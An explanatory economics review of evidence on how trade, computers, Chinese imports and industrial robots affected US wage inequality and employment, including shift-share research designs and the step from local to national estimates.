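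Edwards and Lawrence (2010), in *US Trade and Wages*, think the evidence does not support blaming these imports for much of the rise in inequality. They stress that the standard theory assumes Americans still make the same goods as the exporting countries, a condition called incomplete specialization. If no American factory makes cheap clothing, the clothing equation above no longer applies, and a further fall in the price of clothing benefits American shoppers, including unskilled ones. Krugman and his critics therefore disagree mostly about what American workers would make if the imports stopped. Industry averages can't settle that question.

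### Imported parts and high-technology capital

In early studies, economists often credited technology because the shift toward skilled workers happened mostly within industries. They expected trade to shrink some industries and expand others, and technology to change the mix of workers within each one. Eli Berman, John Bound and Zvi Griliches found that about two thirds of the growth in nonproduction workers' share of manufacturing employment between 1979 and 1987 took place within industries. Nonproduction workers include managers, engineers and clerks, and economists often use them as a proxy for skilled labor.

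Imported parts make it hard to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. A carmaker that starts buying its wiring abroad sheds assembly workers and keeps its engineers, so its workforce becomes more skilled, just as it would if the company had automated the assembly. Feenstra and Hanson (1999), in *The Impact of Outsourcing and High-Technology Capital on Wages*, therefore measured trade by outsourcing, meaning imports of intermediate inputs. Few statistics record where a company's parts come from, so they multiplied each industry's purchases of each input by the share of that input that the whole country imports. On this measure, foreign inputs rose from 6.5 percent of manufacturers' purchases of materials in 1972 to 11.6 percent in 1990.

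They then compared outsourcing with computers and other high-technology capital across 447 manufacturing industries from 1979 to 1990. During those years the pay of nonproduction workers relative to production workers rose by about 0.7 percent a year. Their estimate takes two steps, which rest on the same link between prices and costs as the clothing example:

1. They add each industry's productivity growth to the growth of its price, net of materials. This sum is the amount by which the industry can raise its payments to workers and owners of capital. A regression then estimates how much of it goes with outsourcing and how much with computers.
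2. They regress each of those parts on the shares of production labor, nonproduction labor and capital in the industry's costs. The coefficients are the wage changes that outsourcing alone, or computers alone, would have required.

A simple regression of prices on cost shares cannot separate the effects of computers and trade on wages. Feenstra and Hanson showed that, once corrected for differences in pay across industries, the regression returns the actual wage changes, whatever caused them.

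The answer depended heavily on how they measured computers. The table gives the approximate share of the rise in nonproduction workers' relative wage that each cause explains.

| Measure of computers | Outsourcing | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capital, counting gains and losses in the value of machines | 15% | 35% |
| Share of capital, ignoring those gains and losses | 25% | 20% |
| Share of new investment | 10% | the entire rise |

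The first two measures weight each type of capital by what it costs to use for a year. Suppose a $1,000 computer wears out at 10 percent a year, loses another 20 percent of its value because newer models are cheaper, and ties up money that could earn 4 percent. It costs $340 a year if the 20 percent loss is counted and $140 if it is not. Computers lose value unusually fast, so they make up a larger share of capital on the first measure, which counts that loss. It is hard to say which measure is better, because a company choosing equipment must guess how quickly it will become obsolete. Feenstra and Hanson prefer both to the investment measure.

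The results also depend on whether an industry's prices are assumed to respond to its productivity. *Productivity Measurement and the Impact of Trade and Technology on Wages* (Feenstra and Hanson 1997), an earlier version covering 1972 to 1990, found that high-technology capital other than computers was the most important cause if prices did not respond. If they did, computers were the most important, with an effect 50 percent greater than that of outsourcing. *Globalization, Outsourcing, and Wage Inequality*, a 1996 paper by the same two economists, had attributed 31 to 51 percent of the increase in relative demand for skilled labor to outsourcing. The 1999 percentages are best read as evidence that both causes mattered within manufacturing, but they provide little evidence about which mattered more.

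These estimates cover the wage gap between nonproduction and production workers in manufacturing, which accounts for only a small part of the rise in US wage inequality. Most Americans worked outside manufacturing. Outsourcing seems to have widened the gap by raising nonproduction workers' real pay, since the real wages of production workers were probably unaffected.

### Equipment that complements skill

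To explain the college premium across the whole economy, Per Krusell, Lee Ohanian, José-Víctor Ríos-Rull and Giovanni Violante added equipment to the supply-and-demand model in a paper published in 2000. They let equipment replace unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones, which economists call capital–skill complementarity. Cheaper machines then raise the premium without any separate trend in technology. If S, U and E stand for the growth rates of skilled labor, unskilled labor and equipment, their model implies

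change in premium = −(1/εU)(S − U) + (1/εS − 1/εU) · m · (E − S).

Here εU and εS are the elasticities of substitution between equipment and unskilled labor and between equipment and skilled labor, and m is equipment's share of the combined cost of equipment and skilled labor. They estimated εU at 1.67 and εS at 0.67. Suppose m is 0.4, skilled labor grows 5 log points faster than unskilled labor, and equipment grows 10 points faster than skilled labor. Supply lowers the premium by 3 points and equipment raises it by about 3.6, so the premium rises by about 0.6 points despite the faster growth of skilled labor.

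Krusell and his co-authors found that the quantities of equipment, skilled labor and unskilled labor could account for much of the movement in the US skill premium, which let economists replace an unexplained trend with measured quantities. But equipment and the demand for skill both grew steadily, and Acemoglu objected in 2002 that a national time series can hardly distinguish the effect of equipment from that of some other trend that favored educated workers.

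### Who works with a computer

Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019) studied this problem with data on individual workers in *Changes in Between-Group Inequality*. The Current Population Survey asked people in five years between 1984 and 2003 whether they used a computer directly at work. The share of all working hours spent in jobs with a computer rose from 27 to 58 percent. It rose from 46 to 86 percent among college graduates and from 22 to 45 percent among everyone else.

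The model has 30 groups of workers, defined by sex, age and schooling, and 30 occupations. Each worker chooses the occupation and the equipment, either a computer or other tools, that together pay best. Members of the same group have different talents, so they spread across many combinations. The share of group g that uses equipment k in occupation o is

π(g, k, o) = v(g, k, o)^θ / Σ v(g, k′, o′)^θ,

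where v is the pay the combination offers for a given amount of effective labor, and the sum covers all combinations. The parameter θ is higher when individual talents vary less, and then a small change in pay moves more people. Burstein and colleagues estimated it at 1.81.

Total computer use would have risen even without better computers, because the number of graduates increased and office occupations grew. Burstein and colleagues therefore infer the improvement in computers from changes in computer use within each group of workers and occupation. If women with high-school diplomas in clerical jobs went from working equal hours with and without computers to working three times as many hours with them as without, the formula would imply that computers, allowing for their price, became 3^(1/1.81), or about 1.8, times as productive relative to other tools. The economists average this figure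 over all groups and occupations.

The other causes are measured with different data. The number of workers in each group comes directly from the survey. Shifts in demand for occupations, which Burstein and colleagues call occupation shifters, come from changes in each occupation's employment and share of total pay. The residual is the change in a group's productivity that the model still needs to match the group's actual wage. It applies equally in every occupation and with every tool, and Burstein and colleagues suggest that it reflects such things as discrimination and the quality of schools and health care. Because the model assumes competitive pay, the residual must also include any effects of changes in unions, minimum wages and rents that the other terms don't capture.

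They then ran the model with one cause at a time. The table uses figures for 1984 to 2003, in log points, from the online appendix to the 2019 paper.

| Cause | College premium | Men's pay relative to women's |
|---|---|---|
| Changing numbers of workers in each group | −11.3 | +4.1 |
| Demand for occupations | +4.9 | −6.9 |
| Computers | +15.9 | −4.6 |
| Residual | +5.5 | −5.8 |
| Actual change | +15.1 | −13.3 |

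The paper's best-known result is that computers account for roughly 60 percent of the rise in the college premium, and computers and occupation demand together for roughly 80 percent. These are percentages of the 26.3 points that the three demand-side causes added to the premium. The premium actually rose by 15.1 points, because the growing supply of graduates offset much of the increase in demand, and computers alone would account for 105 percent of that smaller rise.

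Computers raise the graduate wage premium in two ways. Graduates use them more than other people in the same occupation, and graduates also work in occupations where everyone uses them more. The second effect depends on ρ, the elasticity of substitution between occupations. Better computers make office work more productive but also cheaper, so pay in office jobs rises only if customers buy a lot more of that work when its price falls. Burstein and colleagues estimate ρ at 1.81, which is high enough for pay to rise. Women benefit only through the second effect, because they use computers more than men overall but no more than men in similar occupations.

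These findings are sensitive to the choice of parameters. Alternative estimates of θ and ρ put computers' share of the upward push between about 45 and 94 percent. With ρ at 1.10, the bottom of its confidence interval, the share falls to 37 percent and demand for occupations becomes the larger cause. When Burstein and colleagues leave computers out of the model and keep only occupations, the residual grows from 5.5 to 14.3 points.

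Supply also matters less in the model than in the Katz–Murphy equation. College graduates' hours grew 47 log points relative to other workers', which lowered the premium by 11 points in the model. With σ at 1.62, the estimate from Autor and colleagues, the same growth would have lowered it by about 29 points, and demand would have had to add 44 points instead of 26. The two approaches measure supply slightly differently, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

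Earlier research compared the pay of computer users with that of other workers, and in 1993 Alan Krueger found that the users earned more. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 1997 that workers who are paid more for other reasons may be the ones who get computers, and they found a similar wage advantage for German workers who used pencils. Burstein and colleagues largely avoid this objection because they infer the improvement in computers from workers' choices, not from users' higher pay. But their measure of technology is narrow, since a computer counts only if it has something like a typewriter keyboard, which excludes automated assembly lines. The survey data also don't show how many hours a person spent using a computer, and the government stopped asking about computer use after 2003.

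### Why the shares do not add up

Trade was one reason computers became so cheap. American producers supplied about 80 percent of the computers and office machines that Americans bought in 1984 and only 26 percent in 2003. For other equipment, their share fell from 83 to 65 percent. *Accounting for Changes in Between-Group Inequality* (Burstein, Morales and Vogel 2015, working-paper version) uses these figures to estimate what would have happened without trade in equipment.

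In that calculation, closing the border multiplies the price of a type of equipment by s^(−1/ε), where s is the domestic share of purchases and ε is the trade elasticity, a measure of how readily buyers switch between countries when prices change. With ε at 3.5, computers would have cost about 7 percent more without trade in 1984 and 47 percent more in 2003, compared with 5 percent and 13 percent more for other equipment. Trade therefore made computers cheaper relative to other equipment, which in the model is equivalent to an improvement in computers.

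Burstein and colleagues estimate that the college premium rose 2.1 log points more than it would have without trade in equipment. The figure is 1.3 points if ε is 5.5 and 5.0 points if ε is 1.5. These points are already part of the 15.9 they attribute to computers, so adding the two would count them twice. In 2013, Fernando Parro and, separately, Burstein, Javier Cravino and Vogel studied the same channel by adding the capital–skill complementarity of Krusell and his co-authors to models of international trade.

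Technology can also increase trade, since computers and cheap communication make it easier to manage suppliers abroad. If a company would not have moved its assembly work overseas without new software, the lost jobs are an effect of both trade and technology. A regression that includes both outsourcing and computers, like Feenstra and Hanson's, still has to divide such joint effects between the two.

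The percentages also describe different things:

| Study | Wage gap and period | Trade | Computers | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borjas and colleagues | College and high school, 1980–1995 | 5% | not measured | the actual rise |
| Feenstra and Hanson | Nonproduction and production workers in manufacturing, 1979–1990 | 15% | 35% | the actual rise |
| Burstein and colleagues | College and everyone else, 1984–2003 | partly inside the computers' share | 60% | the upward push from demand |

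The 5 percent in the first row and the 60 percent in the last cannot be added because they are shares of different quantities. Even Burstein and colleagues' model counts some of trade's effect under other headings. When companies move call centers or bookkeeping abroad, US demand for those occupations falls, and the model counts this as part of the shift in occupation demand, which added 4.9 points to the premium. In an extension of the model, they show how to separate out this part using each occupation's imports and exports, but data on trade by occupation were too scarce for them to do it.

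## Chinese imports and the shift-share design

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson 2013) compared places because the effects of trade and computers had been hard to separate in national data. It followed the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States, clusters of counties whose residents mostly work within the cluster, from 1990 to 2007. Cheap Chinese furniture threatens a town full of furniture factories far more than a town full of insurance offices, so the furniture town should do worse if imports matter.

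Imports from China suited this comparison because they grew quickly. In 2007 dollars, they rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, while US exports to China reached only $57 billion. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent.

### From industries to regions

Statistics on imports exist for industries, not for towns. Autor and his co-authors therefore translated each industry's imports into a score for each region:

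exposure of region r = Σ (share of industry i in r's employment) × (shock to industry i).

Economists call this a shift-share measure. The shifts are the industry-wide shocks, which are the same for every region, and the shares are each region's mix of jobs.

Suppose furniture imports rise by 50 units per American furniture worker. A region with 20 percent of its jobs in furniture scores 0.20 × 50 = 10, and a region with 2 percent scores 1. If the second region also has 10 percent of its jobs in toys, and toy imports rise by 90 units per toy worker, its score is also 10. The two regions now count as equally exposed although they have almost no industry in common.

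The China study measures the shock to each industry as the growth in US imports from China, in thousands of dollars, per US worker in that industry. The sum covers 397 manufacturing industries. In the median commuting zone, exposure grew by $890 per worker in the 1990s and at a rate of $2,110 per decade from 2000 to 2007. The increase was about twice as large in a zone at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th. Among the largest zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando the least.

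Manufacturing's share of a zone's employment explains less than a quarter of the differences in exposure between zones, and the rest comes from which goods the factories made. Autor and colleagues control for the manufacturing share, so they mostly compare zones with similar shares of manufacturing, some making toys or clothes and others making goods that China did not yet sell.

### What other rich countries bought

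Imports from China also rise when Americans want more of a product. In a boom for mobile phones, American producers and Chinese exporters can both sell more, and a regression on actual imports would make Chinese competition look harmless. Economists deal with this by using an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by moving the suspected cause.

Autor and colleagues built theirs from the purchases of eight other countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If China's exports of toys surge in all of these at once, the likely reason is that Chinese factories got better or trade barriers fell, and not that American children wanted more toys. The calculation has two steps:

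1. They compute each zone's exposure again, using the eight countries' imports from China in place of American imports, and employment shares from ten years earlier. Each $1,000 of exposure predicted this way goes with $815 of actual exposure.
2. They regress the change in a zone's employment or pay on the predicted part of its exposure alone.

Each $1,000 of imports per worker lowers the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by 0.17 percentage points in the simple regression and by 0.60 points with the instrument. Autor and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the difference to errors in measuring local employment.

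The instrument fails if demand for the same goods rose in all the rich countries together, but no single group of goods accounts for the result. Leaving out computers, an obvious candidate for shared demand, raises the estimated loss from 0.60 to 0.68 points, as one would expect if shared demand had offset some of it. Leaving out steel, glass and cement, demand for which rose with housing booms in several countries, lowers the loss to 0.57. Leaving out clothing, shoes and textiles, where China dominates world exports, lowers it to 0.51.

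### Jobs, pay and transfers

The table gives the effects of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over ten years, close to the gap in exposure between zones at the 25th and 75th percentiles from 2000 to 2007.

| Outcome in a commuting zone | Effect of $1,000 more imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Working-age people in manufacturing jobs | −0.60 points |
| Working-age people in other jobs | −0.18 points (could be zero) |
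| Working-age people unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Working-age people neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
| Average weekly pay | −0.76 log points |
| Average weekly pay in manufacturing | +0.15 log points (could be zero) |
| Average weekly pay outside manufacturing | −0.76 log points |
| Government transfers per resident | +$58 a year |
| Household wage income per working-age adult | −$549 a year |

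Before 2007, employment outside manufacturing did not grow to make up for the lost factory jobs, and the zones' populations barely changed, though the population estimates are imprecise. The number of people unemployed or out of the labor force therefore rose by nearly as much as factory employment fell. Older trade theory had predicted that displaced workers would move to other industries or towns.

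Wages fell outside manufacturing but not within it, even though manufacturing was the sector that imports hit. Manufacturers may have laid off their lowest-paid workers first, which would raise the average wage among those who stayed. In other sectors, laid-off workers competed for jobs while local shops and builders lost customers, and both pushed pay down.

The $58 in extra transfers fell far short of replacing the lost earnings. About $18 of it was medical benefits, $10 Social Security retirement benefits and $8 disability insurance. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for people who lose their jobs to imports, accounted for 23 cents. Roughly one in ten of those who lost work went onto disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die.

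Autor and colleagues also estimated how much of the national decline in manufacturing employment came from China. Average exposure rose by about $1,140 per worker in the 1990s and $1,840 from 2000 to 2007. Multiplying the total by 0.596 points per $1,000 gives a loss of 1.78 percentage points, which is 44 percent of the actual 4.07-point fall. But only about half of the variation in exposure came from Chinese supply. The rest came from American demand, which probably does less harm to American factories. Counting only the supply half gives 21 percent, or about 1.5 million jobs. For both figures, Autor and colleagues treat a difference between zones as a national loss. They defend this by pointing to the US trade deficit, since exports to China did not create enough factory work elsewhere to offset the losses.

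Exports and imported parts reduce the job losses. The loss of manufacturing jobs is 0.45 points per $1,000 when the measure subtracts exports to China, and 0.49 when it subtracts parts that American firms use. Other countries' experience fits this. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that found large losses in the United States and Britain, which bought much more from China but did not sell much more to it. Losses were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which expanded their exports to China. In Japan, regions specialized in industries with large import growth gained jobs, because many of the imports were parts for Japanese factories.

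### Random shares or random shocks

These numbers measure the effect of imports only if exposed zones would otherwise have done about as well as the others. Exposure combines shares with shocks, and economists have worked out two separate conditions under which it is as good as random, one for the shares and one for the shocks. The same question arises in studies of many other topics. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) report in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* that about an eighth of all instruments in NBER working papers are explicitly shift-share.

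Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift (2020) worked out the condition on shares. They proved that a shift-share estimate is a weighted average of many simpler ones:

β = Σ w(i) × β(i),

where β(i) is the estimate from using industry i's local employment share as the only instrument. The weight w(i), which economists call a Rotemberg weight, is larger for industries with bigger shocks and for industries whose local share predicts exposure well. Each β(i) is a difference-in-differences comparison, which sets the change in places with a lot of industry i against the change in places with little of it. It is valid if both groups would have followed the same trend without the imports.

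Researchers can use the weights to decide which of these comparisons to check. They look at the industries with the largest weights and ask whether places that specialize in them differed in other ways, such as schooling, or were already following different trends before the shock. For the China study, these industries include toys and electronic computers. Much besides Chinese imports has affected computer-making regions, and *Places versus people* leaves out the San Jose zone because its growth in high-wage jobs outside manufacturing was so unusual.

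The assumption that shares are random is more plausible in some studies than in others. Borusyak and colleagues give the example of Cuban immigration, where a city's earlier share of Cuban immigrants predicts where new Cubans settle and has few other consequences for wages. A town's share of jobs in furniture exposes it to imports, but also to the price of wood, the housing market and new woodworking machines. Any of these would break the assumption of equal trends.

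The condition on shocks, which Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel worked out in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018), allows the towns to differ. If a government drew each industry's subsidy by lottery, furniture towns might be poorer than software towns and declining for reasons of their own, but the lottery would be as likely to favor furniture as software. A region's average of many random draws would also be random, whatever its mix of industries. The subsidies don't have to come from a lottery, as long as they are not systematically higher in industries concentrated in regions that would have grown or declined anyway.

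The China shock estimates assume that Chinese exports did not grow fastest in the industries whose American towns were already in trouble. Places that were declining before Chinese imports arrived probably had other problems, so Autor, Dorn and Hanson regressed changes in manufacturing employment in the 1970s and 1980s on the imports that came later. If the exposed zones had long been in decline, the coefficients should be clearly negative. They were +0.43 for the 1970s and −0.13 for the 1980s, compared with −0.89 for the 1990s. This is evidence against a steady decline, but weaker evidence against one that was already accelerating, since the coefficient was falling before Chinese imports took off.

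Most economists who use the China shock now rely on the condition on shocks. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) explains why it suits this case better. Older shift-share studies used an industry's national growth as the shift, whereas the China studies compare exports to America with exports to similar countries to isolate what changed in China. One such change is Beijing's planning. Ma (2026), in *China’s 5-year plans significantly impact American factories*, reports on a US study that found job cuts and lower investment at American plants in industries that the five-year plans target. These plans come from outside the US economy, though Chinese officials could favor industries in which they already expect American producers to weaken.

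The design also requires many shocks, because with only three or four industries, even random shocks could happen to hit the declining towns. The China data do well on this requirement. Across manufacturing industries, the shocks average about $7,000 per worker, with a standard deviation of about $21,000.

The shares must also add up to one. In the China study they add up only to manufacturing's share of a zone's jobs, because only manufacturing industries receive a shock. Even if those shocks were random and averaged 7, expected exposure would be 2.1 in a zone with 30 percent of its jobs in manufacturing and 0.7 in a zone with 10 percent. Comparing the two zones would mix up the effect of imports with everything else that happened to manufacturing regions.

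The remedy is to control for the zone's manufacturing share and let its effect differ between the 1990s and the 2000s, because the average shock was larger in the second period. The original study controlled for the manufacturing share but did not let its effect change. Borusyak and his co-authors found that their fuller control reduces the standard deviation of the instrument from 1.55 to 1.06 and cuts the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs by roughly half. The estimates that Chinese imports explain 44 and 21 percent of the manufacturing decline would also shrink.

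### Regions with the same industries

Even a valid estimate can look more precise than it is. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018) showed this in *Shift-Share Designs*. They kept the actual 1990 employment shares and the actual changes in employment and pay in the 722 commuting zones between 2000 and 2007, but replaced the shocks to 396 manufacturing industries with random numbers, so the true effect was zero. They did this 30,000 times and tested each time whether the random shocks appeared to affect the zones.

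A sound test at the 5 percent level should find an effect in 5 percent of the samples. With a common type of standard error, the tests found an effect on the employment rate in 48.5 percent of them and on manufacturing employment in 55.7 percent. Allowing for similarities among zones in the same state, as most studies of local labor markets do, lowered these figures only to 38.1 and 44.8 percent.

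Ordinary standard errors treat regions, or at least states, as independent. But a shock to the furniture industry affects furniture regions in both North Carolina and Mississippi, whether or not the researcher has measured it. Ten furniture regions may contain little more information than one, so standard errors that count them as ten are too small. In the experiment, the ordinary standard errors were on average about half the size they should have been.

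The correction of Adão and colleagues adds up the errors by industry instead of by state. In its simplest form,

variance of β = Σ g(i)² R(i)² / (Σ x(r)²)², where R(i) = Σ s(r, i) e(r).

Here s(r, i) is industry i's share of jobs in region r, and e(r) is the part of region r's outcome that the regression does not explain. The other two terms are the shock g(i) and the exposure x(r), each after removing what the control variables predict. If furniture regions all did worse than the regression predicts, their errors add up in R(furniture) instead of canceling out, and the variance grows. If every region made only one product, the method would amount to grouping regions by product.

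This correction widens the confidence intervals for the effects of Chinese competition by 23 to 66 percent. At the upper end, an interval of −0.79 to −0.40 around the estimate of −0.60 would become roughly −0.92 to −0.27. The effects stay statistically significant, so the correction weakens claims about their exact size more than the claim that imports reduce employment. It hardly changes the confidence interval for a well-known shift-share estimate of how local labor supply responds to wages. The correction works less well when there are few industries or one is very large, and it has to allow for industries whose shocks move together.

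### Places and workers after 2007

China's share of American purchases of manufactured goods rose from 2.0 percent in 2000 to 7.9 percent in 2007, then leveled off. If the harm had been temporary, exposed places should have recovered in the 2010s. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) revisited these places and found more plant closures and larger employment losses where exposure was greater. *Places versus people* used employers' payroll records to follow individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019.

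The exposed places eventually regained more jobs than they had lost. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between a zone one standard deviation above average exposure and a zone with average exposure.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, relative to the working-age population of 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, relative to the working-age population of 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
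| Share of the current working-age population with a job | −1.4 | slightly more than −1 |

Manufacturing never recovered, and the 1.4-point loss is about one in seven of the factory jobs that existed in 2000. The last two rows are consistent because they have different denominators. For example, if a zone with 1,000 working-age adults and 700 jobs gains 50 adults and 21 jobs, it has more jobs than before, but the share of adults with a job falls from 70 to 68.7 percent.

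Most of the new jobs went to people new to the local workforce. After 2010 the exposed zones gained US-born Hispanic workers, many of whom had been children in 2000, and immigrants, largely from Asia. More than half of the job gains were in health care and education, and over 95 percent of the net gain went to college graduates. Employment of white and Black Americans without degrees fell.

Those who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 had a different decade. Economists had expected people to leave places that lost jobs, but the factory workers in exposed zones became less likely to work elsewhere. For each standard deviation of exposure, by 2019:

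- the share still in manufacturing in the same zone was 1.2 points lower;
- the share working in another zone was 1.6 points lower;
- the share in other kinds of work in the same zone was 2.5 points higher.

Together, these leave employment about 0.3 points lower, compared with almost a full point in 2010. Most of the employment gap had closed, but the workers had worse jobs. Those who had earned the least in 2000 fared worst, largely because fewer of them moved up into well-paid work. Workers in the top third of earners lost ground in the 2000s but had nearly caught up by 2019. Even among people who kept factory jobs in the same zone, middle earners became less likely to rise into the top third.

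### The effect on wage inequality

The local estimates imply only a small effect on the pay gap between people with and without a college education. Each $1,000 of imports per worker lowered weekly pay by 0.76 log points among workers with at least some college and by 0.81 points among the rest. Over the rise in average exposure from 1990 to 2007, that difference adds up to less than 0.2 log points. The college premium, which compares somewhat narrower groups, rose by about 7 points a decade between 1979 and 2017. Exposure lowered wages more for college-educated men than for other men, and less for college-educated women than for other women, but none of these differences is precise enough to rely on.

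Pay statistics leave out people without jobs, and the effects differed by education in employment rather than in pay. The same $1,000 reduced the share of college-educated adults in work by 0.42 points and the share of other adults by 1.11 points. If the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first, average pay among those still working fell by less than it would have with the same people employed, and the study understates the damage to less educated workers' wages by an unknown amount. Trade would account for more of the inequality in earnings than it does of the inequality in wages if people without jobs were counted as earning nothing.

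Imports also eliminated relatively well-paid jobs for workers without degrees, which are hard to replace. *Places versus people* sorts industries by whether they pay more or less than the national average for comparable workers, a rough measure of worker rents. In 2000, 83 percent of manufacturing workers without degrees were in high-paying industries, compared with 37 percent of workers without degrees in other sectors. All the net job growth in exposed zones between 2000 and 2019 was in low-paying industries, and most of it was in the bottom third of earnings. When a machinist moves to a warehouse job and loses a rent, the loss adds to within-group inequality, which the college premium does not capture. Autor and colleagues measure these moves between kinds of jobs but do not estimate how much they contributed to the national rise in wage inequality.

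Between 2000 and 2007, average weekly pay fell about 0.8 percent more in a commuting zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports than in one at the 25th. A loss of this size is serious for the people who live there, but it is small compared with the gap between college and high-school pay, so differences among places add little to that gap.

These regional comparisons alone cannot show what share of wage inequality is due to Chinese imports, because they leave out effects common to all regions (the "missing intercept"), such as lower consumer prices. In *The China shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson discuss both these benefits and the concentrated costs of adjustment.

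The estimates also can't completely separate trade from technology. Suppose new machines made labor-intensive production unprofitable in every rich country, and China then supplied what those countries had stopped making. Imports from China would surge in both Denmark and the United States, as the instrument requires, but the underlying cause would be automation. Autor, Dorn and Hanson concede that they can't rule this out, but they point to changes specific to China, where manufacturing productivity grew by about 8 percent a year between 1998 and 2007, roughly twice the American rate.

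They also controlled for the share of a zone's jobs in routine occupations. Each extra percentage point of routine jobs goes with a further fall of about 0.25 points in the manufacturing share over a decade. Adding this control hardly changes the estimated effect of imports. Computers and Chinese goods therefore seem to have affected partly different places, although an occupation-based measure may miss machines that replaced workers in factories that were also losing customers to China.

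## Industrial robots and the step from local to national effects

Industrial robots replace factory workers directly, and economists can count the robots. An industrial robot works without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different manual jobs, such as welding, painting or packing. Looms and cranes do not qualify, because they have a single purpose or need an operator. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, surveys suppliers every year and publishes the number of robots by country and industry. According to the IFR, the United States had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s.

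### Counting robots in industries and regions

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, used these figures to study the same 722 commuting zones as the China study. Their exposure measure is also a shift-share, with each industry's growth in robots per worker as the shock. They leave out robots that an industry would have bought just to keep up with its own growth:

penetration = (new robots − output growth × old robots) / workers.

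Suppose an industry with 1,000 workers goes from 2 robots to 10 while its output grows 50 percent. Growing in proportion to output would account for one of the eight new robots, so penetration is 7 robots per thousand workers.

American companies may buy robots for reasons that affect jobs directly, such as a union pushing up wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted American exposure from the spread of robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. These countries have aged faster, and a shortage of middle-aged production workers encouraged their factories to automate. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its experience seemed a poor guide to American industry.

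The design shares the weaknesses of other shift-share studies, and the data cover only 19 industries, with 38 percent of all robots in car making. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that their results do not depend on the car industry, and that their standard errors stay about the same size when they allow for shared industry shocks. Exposed regions were not already on different trends between 1970 and 1990. American robot counts by industry begin only in 2004, so Acemoglu and Restrepo scaled up the increase from 2004 to 2007 to represent fourteen years.

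Economists can separate the effects of robots from those of Chinese imports more easily than they could for computers. Across manufacturing industries, the correlation between robot penetration and growth in Chinese imports is −0.39, so robots tended to spread more in industries where Chinese imports grew less.

### Effects on exposed regions

The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that an increase of this size lowered the share of a region's population with a job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a region with no exposure. The employment loss is about six jobs per robot. By a similar comparison, Chinese imports lowered the employment share by about 1 point.

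Most of the lost jobs were outside the factories. In one version of the estimate, the total decline is 0.45 points, of which manufacturing accounts for 0.16. Construction, shops and personal services lost most of the rest, because people who had lost factory pay spent less locally.

Wages fell mainly among lower-paid workers, with statistically clear losses below the 35th percentile of the wage distribution. These losses extend up to the 85th percentile among workers without college degrees, but only to the 15th among college graduates. Robots therefore seem to have widened wage inequality within exposed regions. Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised, however, that people with advanced degrees did not gain.

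When they extended the data to 2014, the employment effect was 40 percent smaller and the wage effect 40 percent larger. They suggest that some of the lost jobs may have come back as wages continued to adjust.

### The missing intercept

All these figures compare more exposed regions with less exposed ones. They leave out the missing intercept, which here is anything robots did to every region at once. Imagine a country in which half the regions use robots:

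| Effect of robots on wages | Regions without robots | Regions with robots | Difference | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots make every region poorer | −2% | −3% | −1 point | −2.5% |
| Robots make every region richer | +2% | +1% | −1 point | +1.5% |

A comparison of regions gives the same answer in both rows.

*From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Benjamin Moll, expresses the problem in one equation:

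y(r) = α + βx(r) + γX.

Here y(r) is the outcome in region r, x(r) is the region's own exposure and X is the average exposure of all regions. A comparison of regions can estimate β, but the national effect is β + γ. If regions with robots have an exposure of 2 and the others 0, then X is 1. In the table, β is −0.5 in both rows, but γ is −2 in the first and +2 in the second. Multiplying β by the national average gives a loss of 0.5 percent, which is wrong in both cases. The slides use the China study as an example of multiplying a local estimate by national exposure in this way.

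For robots, γ could be positive or negative. Cheaper cars benefit buyers everywhere, and higher profits benefit every region if shareholders live all over the country. But plants with robots may take customers from plants in regions without them.

### From regions to the nation

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the missing part with a model in which regions trade with one another. They proceed in four steps:

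1. They describe each region's economy. Robots take over some tasks from workers, which reduces hiring, but they also cut costs, which increases it. Each region sells goods to the others and produces services for its own residents. A region's wages and employment then depend on its own exposure and on national terms, such as the prices of goods from elsewhere and the country's total capital income.
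2. They take most parameters from other evidence. For example, robots cut the cost of a task by 30 percent, and one robot does the work of three people.
3. They choose the two remaining parameters so that the model reproduces the local estimates of −0.39 and −0.77. One is the response of labor supply to wages. The other is the response of robot supply to price, including the services of the local firms that install and program robots.
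4. They calculate the effect on the whole country with the national terms included.

The national losses are a little over half the local ones because other regions gain from cheaper goods and capital income. Nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment share by 0.2 points, or about 400,000 jobs, and wages by 0.42 percent. Each robot eliminates about 3.3 jobs nationally, compared with six locally. The model also implies that capital income rises by 1.87 percent.

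The national estimate depends on how much robots reduce costs. In the model, robots lower wages and employment unless the saving is large enough to raise them. The estimate also depends on the fitted parameters, which imply that robot services are in fairly short supply, so part of the saving goes to the firms that install and make robots instead of lowering prices. The parameters also imply that people work about 6 percent more when wages rise by 1 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider this very strong response consistent with short-run movements in employment and wages. The model links regions only through trade and capital income, and it leaves out migration and the new kinds of work that technology may create.

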